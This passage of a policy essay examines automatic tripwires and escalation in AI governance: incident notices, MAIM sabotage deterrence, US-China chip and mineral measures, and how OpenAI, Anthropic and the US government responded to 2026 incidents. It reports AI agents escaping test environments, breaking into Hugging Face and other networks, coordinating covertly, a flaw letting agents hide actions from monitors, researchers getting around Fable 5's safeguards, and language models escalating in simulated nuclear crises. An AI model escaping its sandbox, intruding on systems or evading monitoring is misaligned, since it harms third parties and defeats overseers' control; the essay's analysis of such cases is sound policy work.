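The larger problem is that an innocent government may be unable to produce the evidence. If China comes to expect the list and doesn't get it, the chance of an attack rises to about 53 percent by the same figures. Washington might fail to send the list simply because the developer had kept poor logs, or had lost control of the agents and couldn't stop them. Keeping complete records of what agents do, and being able to shut them all down quickly, therefore helps prevent a war as well as a data breach. Governments can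 require companies to do both in peacetime.

### What a warning gives away

There are good reasons to keep notices secret. A rival who sees a notice that a model is close to a dangerous capability learns how advanced the developer is and roughly when the model will be finished. A thief learns which weights are worth stealing, when the developer may not yet have put the matching security in place. A government considering sabotage learns how long it has to act.

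The sender can reduce these drawbacks by leaving out some details. A notice under the 1988 agreement gives the time and place of a missile's flight but not the reason for it. A compute notice could similarly give the week when a training run will pass $10^{26}$ FLOP but omit the data center's location and the training method. Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

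Shortening the notice period helps only against a rival that has no access yet. Planning a break-in at a data center probably takes weeks, so a day's warning is little use to such a rival. But an intelligence agency that already has a way into the developer's network could make good use of that day. A shorter period also gives honest recipients less time.

States can also give misleading notice. The Vienna Document requires them to invite foreign observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. Russia declared about 12,700 troops for its 2017 Zapad exercise with Belarus, but Western governments said the real number was several times higher. In early 2022, Russia said its forces in Belarus were taking part in exercises that would end on February 20. On February 24, some of those forces invaded Ukraine. Governments that had relied on the announcement would have been badly prepared.

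An AI developer could exploit notices in a similar way. It might announce that its model was nearing a threshold to impress investors, or to make a rival prepare for a halt that never came. It might understate the size of a training run to avoid an inspection. Cloud providers and chip owners could check some claims about compute, but a claim that a model is "close" to a capability is nearly impossible to disprove. Notice also gives rivals time to act before a response takes effect, for example by rushing to finish a run.

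Announcing that a rule exists therefore does the least harm, and there are strong reasons to publish every rule and its threshold. Announcing a response also seems worthwhile in most cases, because others will soon see a halt or a new restriction anyway, and an explanation saves them from guessing the reason. Incident notices embarrass the sender, but the victim may already know that something has happened. Early warning of a capability is the hardest case, because it reveals the most and is the least reliable. A developer could limit the damage by first warning a shared auditor or a government institute, which could then warn others without naming the developer. However, there are only a few frontier developers, so the others could often guess which one it was.

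A notification system also makes a missing notice more alarming. Russian officers in 1995 were used to hearing about launches in advance, so a rocket that nobody had told them about looked more suspicious than it would have otherwise. If Washington and Beijing get used to hearing about every escaped agent, one that arrives without a notice will look like an attack. That is a reason to begin with the events that companies can detect reliably, and to say openly which ones they can't.

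## How could one triggered response set off another?

Suppose an American agent does turn up in a Chinese network without a notice, and Beijing blocks all traffic from American cloud providers. American companies and other governments will see the block, and some of them may answer it. One response can lead to another in at least four ways:

- A response may itself be another party's trigger. If a government has promised to restrict exports whenever a rival does, one restriction becomes two.
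- Parties may rush to act before a threshold closes the way. A developer that expects a halt next week has a reason to finish its run this week.
- Others may read a protective step as hostile. A company that moves its model to a guarded site after a theft looks, from abroad, much like one that is handing the model to the army.
- A leader may carry out a response that no longer fits the facts, because backing out would hurt his credibility. This is the commitment trap again.

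Rushes and misreadings also happen between parties without tripwires, so the question is whether fixed rules make them more likely or spread them further.

### How long a chain lasts

Biologists use a simple model, called a branching process, to estimate how far an infection will spread. It also works for responses. Suppose four other parties see each response, and each of them reacts with a response of its own with probability 0.2. Each response then produces $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$ further responses on average. Counting the first one, the average chain contains

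$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

responses. If the probability is 0.3, each response produces 1.2 more, and the sum has no limit. The chain grows until the parties run out.

These averages hide a lot of variation. Even at 0.3, many chains die early because nobody happens to react. If $q$ is the chance that a chain dies out by itself, then all four observers must either do nothing or start a chain that dies out too:

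$$q = (0.7 + 0.3q)^4, \quad \text{which gives } q \approx 0.60$$

So about 60 percent of chains would still die out, and the other 40 percent would keep growing. Several harmless episodes in a row are therefore poor evidence that the next one will be harmless.

An automatic rule raises a party's probability of reacting to 1. If one of the four observers reacts automatically and the other three still react with probability 0.2, each response produces an average of $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ more. In this model, one automatic party in four is enough to turn a chain that usually stops into one that can keep growing.

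That counts against automatic sanctions, but not against every automatic response. When a joint trigger makes four developers halt together, all four are certain to respond, but their halts set off nothing further unless someone has made a halt the trigger for another response.

The model assumes that every response has the same number of observers, that they decide independently, and that new parties are always available. In practice, only a few frontier developers and governments matter, so a long chain would have to return to parties that had already acted. Allies react together, and so do companies that read the same news. The model also treats all responses as equally provocative, although a government is surely more likely to answer an attack than a press release, and it omits responses that calm people down. It is useful mainly for showing that a modest change in how readily parties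 react can make a large difference.

### The timetables of 1914

The outbreak of the First World War is the usual example of one triggered response setting off another. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in the 1960s that railway timetables had forced the war on Europe's statesmen. Armies of millions had to move by train, on schedules that staff officers had spent years preparing, and a country that started late risked defeat.

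Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28, 1914, and Russia ordered general mobilization on July 30. The next day Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop, and on August 1 it declared war on Russia. Russia could in principle mobilize and then wait, but Germany hardly could, because its plan was to defeat France before the Russian army was ready, which meant seizing the Belgian city of Liège within days. Russia's response to Austria-Hungary therefore triggered a German invasion of Belgium.

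On August 1 Kaiser Wilhelm II briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, so his plan no longer seemed to fit. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east, but Moltke replied that it could not be done.

Marc Trachtenberg disputes the timetable theory in his winter 1990–91 article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*. He accepts that the mobilization plans were tightly linked but argues that leaders understood the links and stayed in control. On July 29 Germany warned Russia that further mobilization would force Germany to mobilize too, and that a European war would then be hard to prevent. That evening the tsar canceled an order for general mobilization after a telegram from the Kaiser, which shows that the process could still be stopped. He gave the order again the next day, after his foreign minister persuaded him that war was coming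 anyway. In Trachtenberg's view, this was a decision to accept war, made knowingly.

His reply is convincing on the main point, though by most accounts Germany's chancellor learned of the Liège plan only at the end of July. But it should also worry designers of tripwires, because Russia's leaders saw the consequences fairly well and went ahead because they thought the war would come regardless. The usual argument for a clear commitment is that others will hold back if they can see the consequences. The timetables still mattered after Russia's choice, since they left Germany with almost no options between a threat and an attack.

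### The pull of a nearby halt

Stock exchanges have tested automatic halts more often than anyone else. On January 4, 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that would stop trading on its stock markets for 15 minutes if the main index of 300 large companies moved by 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7 percent.

The index fell through both limits on that first day. It did so again on January 7, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four days in effect.

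Avanidhar Subrahmanyam had predicted something like this in a 1994 model, in which traders who fear a halt sell early to avoid getting stuck, pushing the price toward the limit. Researchers call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, a later paper by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, found in a similar model that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely.

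The evidence from actual markets is mixed. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including poor manufacturing figures, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. In March 2020, American markets halted on four days after falling 7 percent, and a study by the exchanges and other firms found no significant magnet effect. The next American limit was 13 percent, so after trading resumed the market could fall another six percentage points before the next halt, compared with two in China.

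A developer near an AI threshold faces a similar temptation. Suppose the first developer announces that it will report a test result in a week, and the second thinks there is a 30 percent chance of failure, which would bring a 30-day halt. Finishing its own run before the report would save the second developer $0.3 \times 30 = 9$ days on average. It might skip some safety tests to finish in time, in which case the notice that was meant to help it plan would make its model less safe.

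The analogy is limited because selling shares moves the price that triggers the halt, while the second developer's rush doesn't change the first developer's score. The rush creates a true magnet effect only if it produces a model that itself crosses the threshold, or if the trigger counts all developers' combined compute.

### Sabotage as the expected response

The most discussed chain of responses between governments is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI system that could dominate it. The other powers would be at the rival's mercy if it kept control of the system, and everyone might be at the system's mercy if it didn't. So the others would sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would be less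 inclined to start one.

MAIM is partly a forecast of what states will do and partly a plan for making those actions less dangerous. The forecast doesn't depend on an agreement, but the stronger forms of the plan, which include inspections, do.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a deterrence proposal against its critics. The proposed tripwire is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. The response begins with covert sabotage and escalates to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step is meant to show growing alarm and give the other side a chance to back down. Governments would also discuss where the lines are and agree on ways to verify what their developers are doing.

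MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because either could retaliate if attacked. But MAIM works by prevention, so Hendrycks and Khoja think critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. Sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it, as long as projects keep failing.

Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development has no line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives three reasons. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state can advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. A model trained to write software also becomes better at AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers can also improve a model a good deal after training, which makes earlier tests out of date.

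Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work even when the line is vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Laws that rely on words like "reasonable" still restrain people. Talks can make the line clearer over time, and if they fail, the other side will learn from an early act of sabotage that it has gone too far.

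This last reply is the weakest. A government that suffers sabotage may not know who did it or why, so it could easily miss the message. Companies' disclosures could add to the confusion. For example, Anthropic's November filing about its automated-research threshold describes something short of a recursion, but a nervous foreign ministry might mistake it for one.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM assumes. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that if it proves too fast, inspections could support drawing the line earlier.

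*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand those inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish the other side for crossing a line if it can't detect the crossing until the inspections are in place. It could threaten something else, such as targets outside AI, but that is closer to blackmail, and the other side would have strong reason to resist.

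**Does it reward whoever strikes first?** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organization RAND, worry about premature attacks based on poor intelligence. The mathematics gives some support to this. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a race to build human-level AI with a nuclear standoff. In the nuclear case, let $\pi$ be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, $V$ the value of succeeding, $D$ the damage from retaliation and $I$ the cost of the attempt. Striking is worthwhile only if $V$ exceeds

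$$V^* = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

If $D$ is 100, $I$ is 1 and $\pi$ is 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 102. If the enemy protects its weapons so that $\pi$ falls to 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 910. Waiting is fairly safe, and it is safer when a war would be more terrible.

In the AI race, waiting isn't safe. Let $\pi$ now be the chance that the leader keeps control of its system. If it does, the follower gets nothing, and if it doesn't, the follower suffers the disaster as well. In simplified form, the follower faces the expected loss $(1-\pi)D$ whether it leads or waits, so $D$ drops out and racing pays whenever

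$$V > \frac{I}{\pi}$$

With the same numbers, that is 2 instead of 102. The result assumes that the rival will go ahead regardless. If the follower's restraint made the leader stop too, waiting would avoid the disaster. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion. In its basic model, the United States and China would both grow most by cooperating, but each ends up sabotaging the other, and the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable.

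Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this as a description of the race, but say that MAIM didn't cause it. They also accept that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. They think an escalation ladder, with talks, is better than leaving states to improvise. They are probably right that states will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. But a published doctrine makes it easier for a government to prepare such attacks and justify them at home, so it could make sabotage more likely, as well as making the target more likely to expect it.

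The threat of sabotage may not deter a state from continuing its AI program. Rehman and colleagues point out that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys, while a state that carries on has some chance of succeeding. MIRI adds that sabotage usually only causes delay, because developers can go back to an earlier saved version of a model. To outweigh the prospect of world dominance, the threat would have to extend beyond AI, where uncontrolled escalation becomes most likely. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, because those are easier to monitor and interrupt.

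Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be worthwhile even if it only slowed a determined state and pushed it toward less reckless methods. That is reasonable, but it is a more modest claim than saying MAIM would deter such a state.

### When better security looks like a threat

MAIM also conflicts with ordinary AI safety policy because it depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to sabotage. Developers' frameworks call for stronger security as models become more dangerous, to prevent theft of the weights, and the same defenses also keep out saboteurs.

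Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They think that if a state does so anyway and refuses to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation of the rival’s belligerent intentions". If a developer meets its own threshold and adds the safeguards it promised, those safeguards could therefore alarm a foreign government.

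According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to use missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously unstable.

Other strategists draw the opposite conclusion about security. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, based on the Cold War. Nuclear powers became less nervous once their weapons could survive a surprise attack, because they no longer had to fire first to avoid losing them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

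The disagreement is about what rivals fear most. Resilience on both sides should calm rivals who mainly fear attack. But if they fear that the other side will finish first and dominate them, its better defenses make matters worse by removing the last way to stop it. A government can at least explain publicly which measures protect weights from theft and which defend against attack, and accept inspections at the same sites.

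### A hypothetical week

In a hypothetical case, an American developer finds on Monday that agents running on its new model have left their test environment and entered a port operator's network. It reports the incident to the US government. Under a joint trigger, a second American developer must halt its largest run by Wednesday. The second developer rushes to finish the run before the deadline and skips a safety test.

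On Wednesday the government orders the first developer to cut off foreign users. The developer can't quickly check who is foreign, so it switches the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Only government engineers keep access, because they are investigating.

By Thursday, officials in Beijing can see that the strongest American model is no longer available to the public, that two leading developers have gone quiet, and that only the US government can use the model. An investigation and a military takeover would both look like this, and the officials think it's too risky to assume it's an investigation. They move Chinese developers' best models into state facilities and stop exports of a mineral that American chipmakers need.

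Washington has promised to answer any new minerals ban with tighter chip controls. It tightens them on Friday, even though the first developer has by then traced the escape to a badly configured test and fixed it. An official who proposed waiting would have to explain why the promise no longer counted.

Nobody in this story lied or attacked anyone, and each party could defend what it did. The chain might have stopped on Wednesday if a message through the new incident channel had given the reason for the restriction and its end date.

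Automatic rules would change the odds considerably. Suppose that Washington's restriction, Beijing's answer and Washington's reply each have a 30 percent chance of following from the step before. The whole chain then has a chance of

$$0.3^3 = 2.7\%$$

If rules make both American steps automatic, the chance rises to 30 percent, and the outcome depends on the judgment of Beijing, the party that knows least about what happened on Monday.

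### Crises that people have played

Researchers have simulated crises of this kind in games. In Intelligence Rising, players act as the leading actors in an AI race, usually in four teams that represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in the designers' experience, the companies generally ended up racing and often stressed safety to governments while giving it less priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying its AI, a concern that the designers say has grown over time. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

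MIRI's essay describes a milder pattern from two tabletop exercises. The United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept making progress, only more slowly. The essay reports no game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though it acknowledges that the sample is limited. If real sabotage resembles sabotage in these games, it is less likely to start a war than critics of MAIM fear, but also less likely to stop a rival's AI development.

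*AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) describes a game at the Hoover Institution in which participants from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension rose between the United States and China over Taiwan. The game tested how people would use AI as a weapon or adviser in a crisis, more than how they would respond to a crisis about AI.

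*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models, including Claude and GPT-5.2, play leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 percent of those at the level of tactical nuclear weapons. Crossing a threshold usually led to counter-escalation. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. In some games, opponents escalated because they expected GPT-5.2 to stay restrained. Models don't face the losses that people would in a nuclear war, so these figures don't estimate how human leaders would act. The results would matter more directly if governments asked such models for advice.

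Games can reveal possibilities that planners have missed, but they are a poor way to measure probabilities. People who sign up for an exercise on AI catastrophe expect a catastrophe, and the designers' assumptions determine whether an act of sabotage succeeds. A better test of automatic rules would run the same crisis many times, with some teams bound by a tripwire and others free to choose their response.

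### Chips for minerals

The United States and China have been responding to each other's restrictions for years. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes much of the sequence, which began with restrictions on chips.

| Date | Measure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US widens its controls on chip technology | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
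| April 2025 | US announces global tariffs | China controls exports of seven rare earths |
| October–November 2025 | Trump and Xi agree on a truce | China suspends the minerals ban for a year |
| November 16, 2026 | US restricts remote access to AI chips | China threatens countermeasures the next day |
| November 24, 2026 | China keeps the minerals ban suspended until January 27 | US announces a planned 20 percent tariff the next day |

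The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't buy at home. The rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), requires exporters to get a license to supply chips to any data center in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a license, with an exception for some American companies.

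The threshold is low. If each chip performs $10^{15}$ operations per second and gets 40 percent of that in practice, 750 of them would take over a year to reach the $10^{25}$ FLOP at which the EU's AI Act applies its systemic-risk rules:

$$\frac{10^{25}}{750 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 386 \text{ days}$$

So the rule would block most serious training in rented data centers if the United States enforces it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign data centers would otherwise have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

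*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) attributes the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. No AI incident set off the rule. Beijing saw it as a breach of what The Business Times describes as a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting its minerals. The next day, China's Commerce Ministry said, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

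The ministry's conditional threat set no deadline for the United States to give way and named no countermeasure. That left Xi free to host a friendly meeting with Trump on November 19. Five days later, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes. The suspension would otherwise have ended on November 27, so China gave up its most obvious chance to retaliate.

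China can carry out such threats. On August 5, after earlier American restrictions, it tightened export controls on drone parts and banned dealings with several American organizations, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). Mondaq's *Caught In The Crossfire* (2026) describes two decrees that give China new legal powers to take countermeasures against foreign states and companies that disrupt its supply chains or apply their laws too far abroad. China has thus prepared its responses in advance, but the decrees leave key terms undefined, so the trigger is vague and officials decide in each case whether to act.

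If the minerals ban had been set to return automatically after any new chip control, American chipmakers and weapons manufacturers would have lost supplies before the two presidents met. The exchange seems to have stayed short because the governments could choose how to respond. A supporter of automatic rules could answer that Washington might not have issued the rule if it had been certain the ban would follow. That is possible, since China's export controls helped make the United States back down in 2025. But Commerce was under pressure over smuggling and might have gone ahead anyway, leaving both countries with the rule and the ban in force.

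The exchange may not be over. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a license, so their deadline is mid-February at the earliest. The trade truce expires on January 10 and the suspension of the minerals ban on January 27, so China will have to decide about both before it knows how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. On November 29 Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, added another trigger. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reports him as saying that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Washington would make that confirmation itself, so it could choose when to do so.

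## Are the promised responses carried out when a trigger fires?

The US government can put off confirming a report of smuggled chips, but a developer that announces that its own model has crossed a threshold must then keep its promise or explain why it won't. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all held back advanced models for safety reasons. Some of these responses followed rules written in advance, but most were new decisions made after something had gone wrong.

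The table gives the main dates. A dash marks a missing date.

| Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April: Anthropic models enter three organizations' systems during tests | Later review of 141,000 test runs | Public on July 30 | — | Halt to external cyber evaluations, announced August 31 |
| May: Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems during a test | — | Public on September 18 | — | — |
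| June: Amazon researchers get around Fable 5's safeguards | By June 12 | June 12, when customers lose access | By June 12 | US order on June 12, lifted June 30 |
| June 18: OpenAI model enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | — | September 10 | September 10 | — |
| July 11–13: OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face by July 16, OpenAI on July 19–20 | By July 21 | — | Two-week training pause, announced August 18 |
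| August 6: OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is at the Critical level | Same day | Public on August 7 | — | Stricter controls from August 7, limited release on September 3 |
| September 20: OpenAI research model gains internet access | — | Public by September 25 | — | Pause until October 1 |

### Finding out late

An incident trigger can't fire until somebody notices the incident. OpenAI told the Australian government about its model's intrusion into the Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. Even California's 15-day deadline runs only from discovery, so a developer can search slowly without breaking it. OpenAI may have found the intrusion during a broad review of its models' activity that began after the Hugging Face attack. By late October, it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI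 training after security overhaul* (2026).

Google took longer to report the May intrusions. It did so only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked about them, according to a list of the year's disclosures in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case, and OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May an internal team saw unapproved internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 didn't grasp how significant this was. Their staff repaired the affected server, and cyber evaluations restarted. By July 8 agents were back on the internet, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's own alarm came on July 19, three days after Hugging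 Face made the intrusion public.

A fixed rule might have helped here. If any unapproved internet access had required OpenAI to stop its cyber evaluations until a senior person had explained it, the sighting in late May would have stopped them about six weeks before the attack. The team that saw the behavior would have had to know that it was a trigger, and the rule would have produced many false alarms, since agents in these tests often look for shortcuts. Even so, a few idle days in May would have been a small loss compared with what followed.

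On September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) published questions to OpenAI about what else it had known. One cites researchers who thought OpenAI had learned by June that its agents had hijacked a German website, and asks when OpenAI discovered that agents were coordinating elsewhere. The questions don't establish that OpenAI concealed anything. But nobody can tell whether a company met a reporting deadline if the company can't say when it discovered the event.

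### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the closest thing in the record to a tripwire that worked. The company's Preparedness Framework defined Critical cyber capability before Astra existed. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

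On the night of August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It introduced isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access, and paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet the new controls. Further tests, including expert assessments against a hardened browser and operating system, led OpenAI to designate Astra as Critical on September 1. Astra was the first model to get that rating, and OpenAI began a limited release two days later.

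The framework requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, and OpenAI began adding them 25 days before it made the formal finding. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. Acting on doubt is good practice because it avoids leaving the model in use under the old rules during a long argument about whether it has crossed the threshold.

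However, the framework left the content of the response to OpenAI, which chose the safeguards, tested them and judged that they were enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests in one set of tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but about one disallowed request in 12 still got past Astra's own refusals in the first set of tests, though there were other filters behind those refusals. OpenAI didn't name a refusal rate that would have been too low for release.

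In his questions, Blumenthal claimed that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and reported that the model never tried to get around an automated reviewer in testing. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and no rule required OpenAI to wait for an outsider to reconcile them.

OpenAI limited Astra's most dangerous function, its advanced cyber capabilities, to a small group of testers. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses such work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also block legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

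OpenAI's truly automatic rules apply to single tasks and runs. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a monitoring system for training and evaluation. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. For customers, a similar monitor stops a suspicious task without a human decision. OpenAI can accept rules this strict because a needless stop does so little harm, but it has never promised to halt a whole training program on the same terms.

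### Pauses that no rule required

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run until August 28, 38 days after it admitted its part in the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety.

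The framework doesn't seem to have required the pause. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol as High, a level at which the framework places few requirements on development. So OpenAI's tripwires barely covered the circumstances of the year's most serious incident, and its managers had to decide what to do from scratch. The company now says it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

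OpenAI paused for the second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

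The 30-minute rule could explain why OpenAI would stop the run in which the escape happened. OpenAI also chose to stop its other runs, and accounts of the reason differ. OpenAI cites the configuration error. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*, a Russian report, places the pause shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. The reason matters to rivals because they can roughly predict the next pause if OpenAI stops whenever a model escapes, but not if it stops when press coverage gets bad enough.

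OpenAI also decided when the pause was over. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI replied that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. Earlier, on September 28, OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorized behavior, again without tying the decision to a published threshold.

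Anthropic's response to its own intrusions was similar. Its staff found them in the review of past test runs, and Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest dated from April. In a post of August 31, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Kahn (2026) listed the training pause among that week's AI news in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*. Halting the evaluations was a natural reaction, because the intrusions had happened during such tests. But a developer also needs these tests to find out whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, so stopping them may disable another tripwire.

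No trigger prompted Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

A blogger at Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside Anthropic can confirm the delay happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on this personal blog, objects that no outsider saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the security work is finished. The blogger also reports that in its share prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of "more than a month". If that is right, Anthropic chose the delay before it reported on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, so the delay was not a response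 to that finding.

The blogger concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and therefore believes that something was moved. That is better evidence than exists for most AI pauses, but it reveals little about how much Anthropic gave up by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, which doesn't suggest that investors thought it had given up much. However, an index provider was adding the stock that same day, and some funds had to buy it.

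These cases suggest that companies sometimes stop without being forced to. OpenAI accepted delays to its main research twice in three months. Because the pauses were discretionary, its staff could review the paused work item by item, restart what was safe and move safety research to the secure systems first, which a flat 30-day halt would not have allowed. But a competitor could not have predicted any of these pauses or how long they would last, so they are of little use in the assurance game, in which each developer stops only if it expects the other to.

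### Who switched off Fable 5?

The US government made the fastest response of the year without having published a trigger for it. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an export control directive that cited national security authorities.

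A US official confirmed in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department sent the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*, although its headline attributes the request to the White House. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is presumably why the order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

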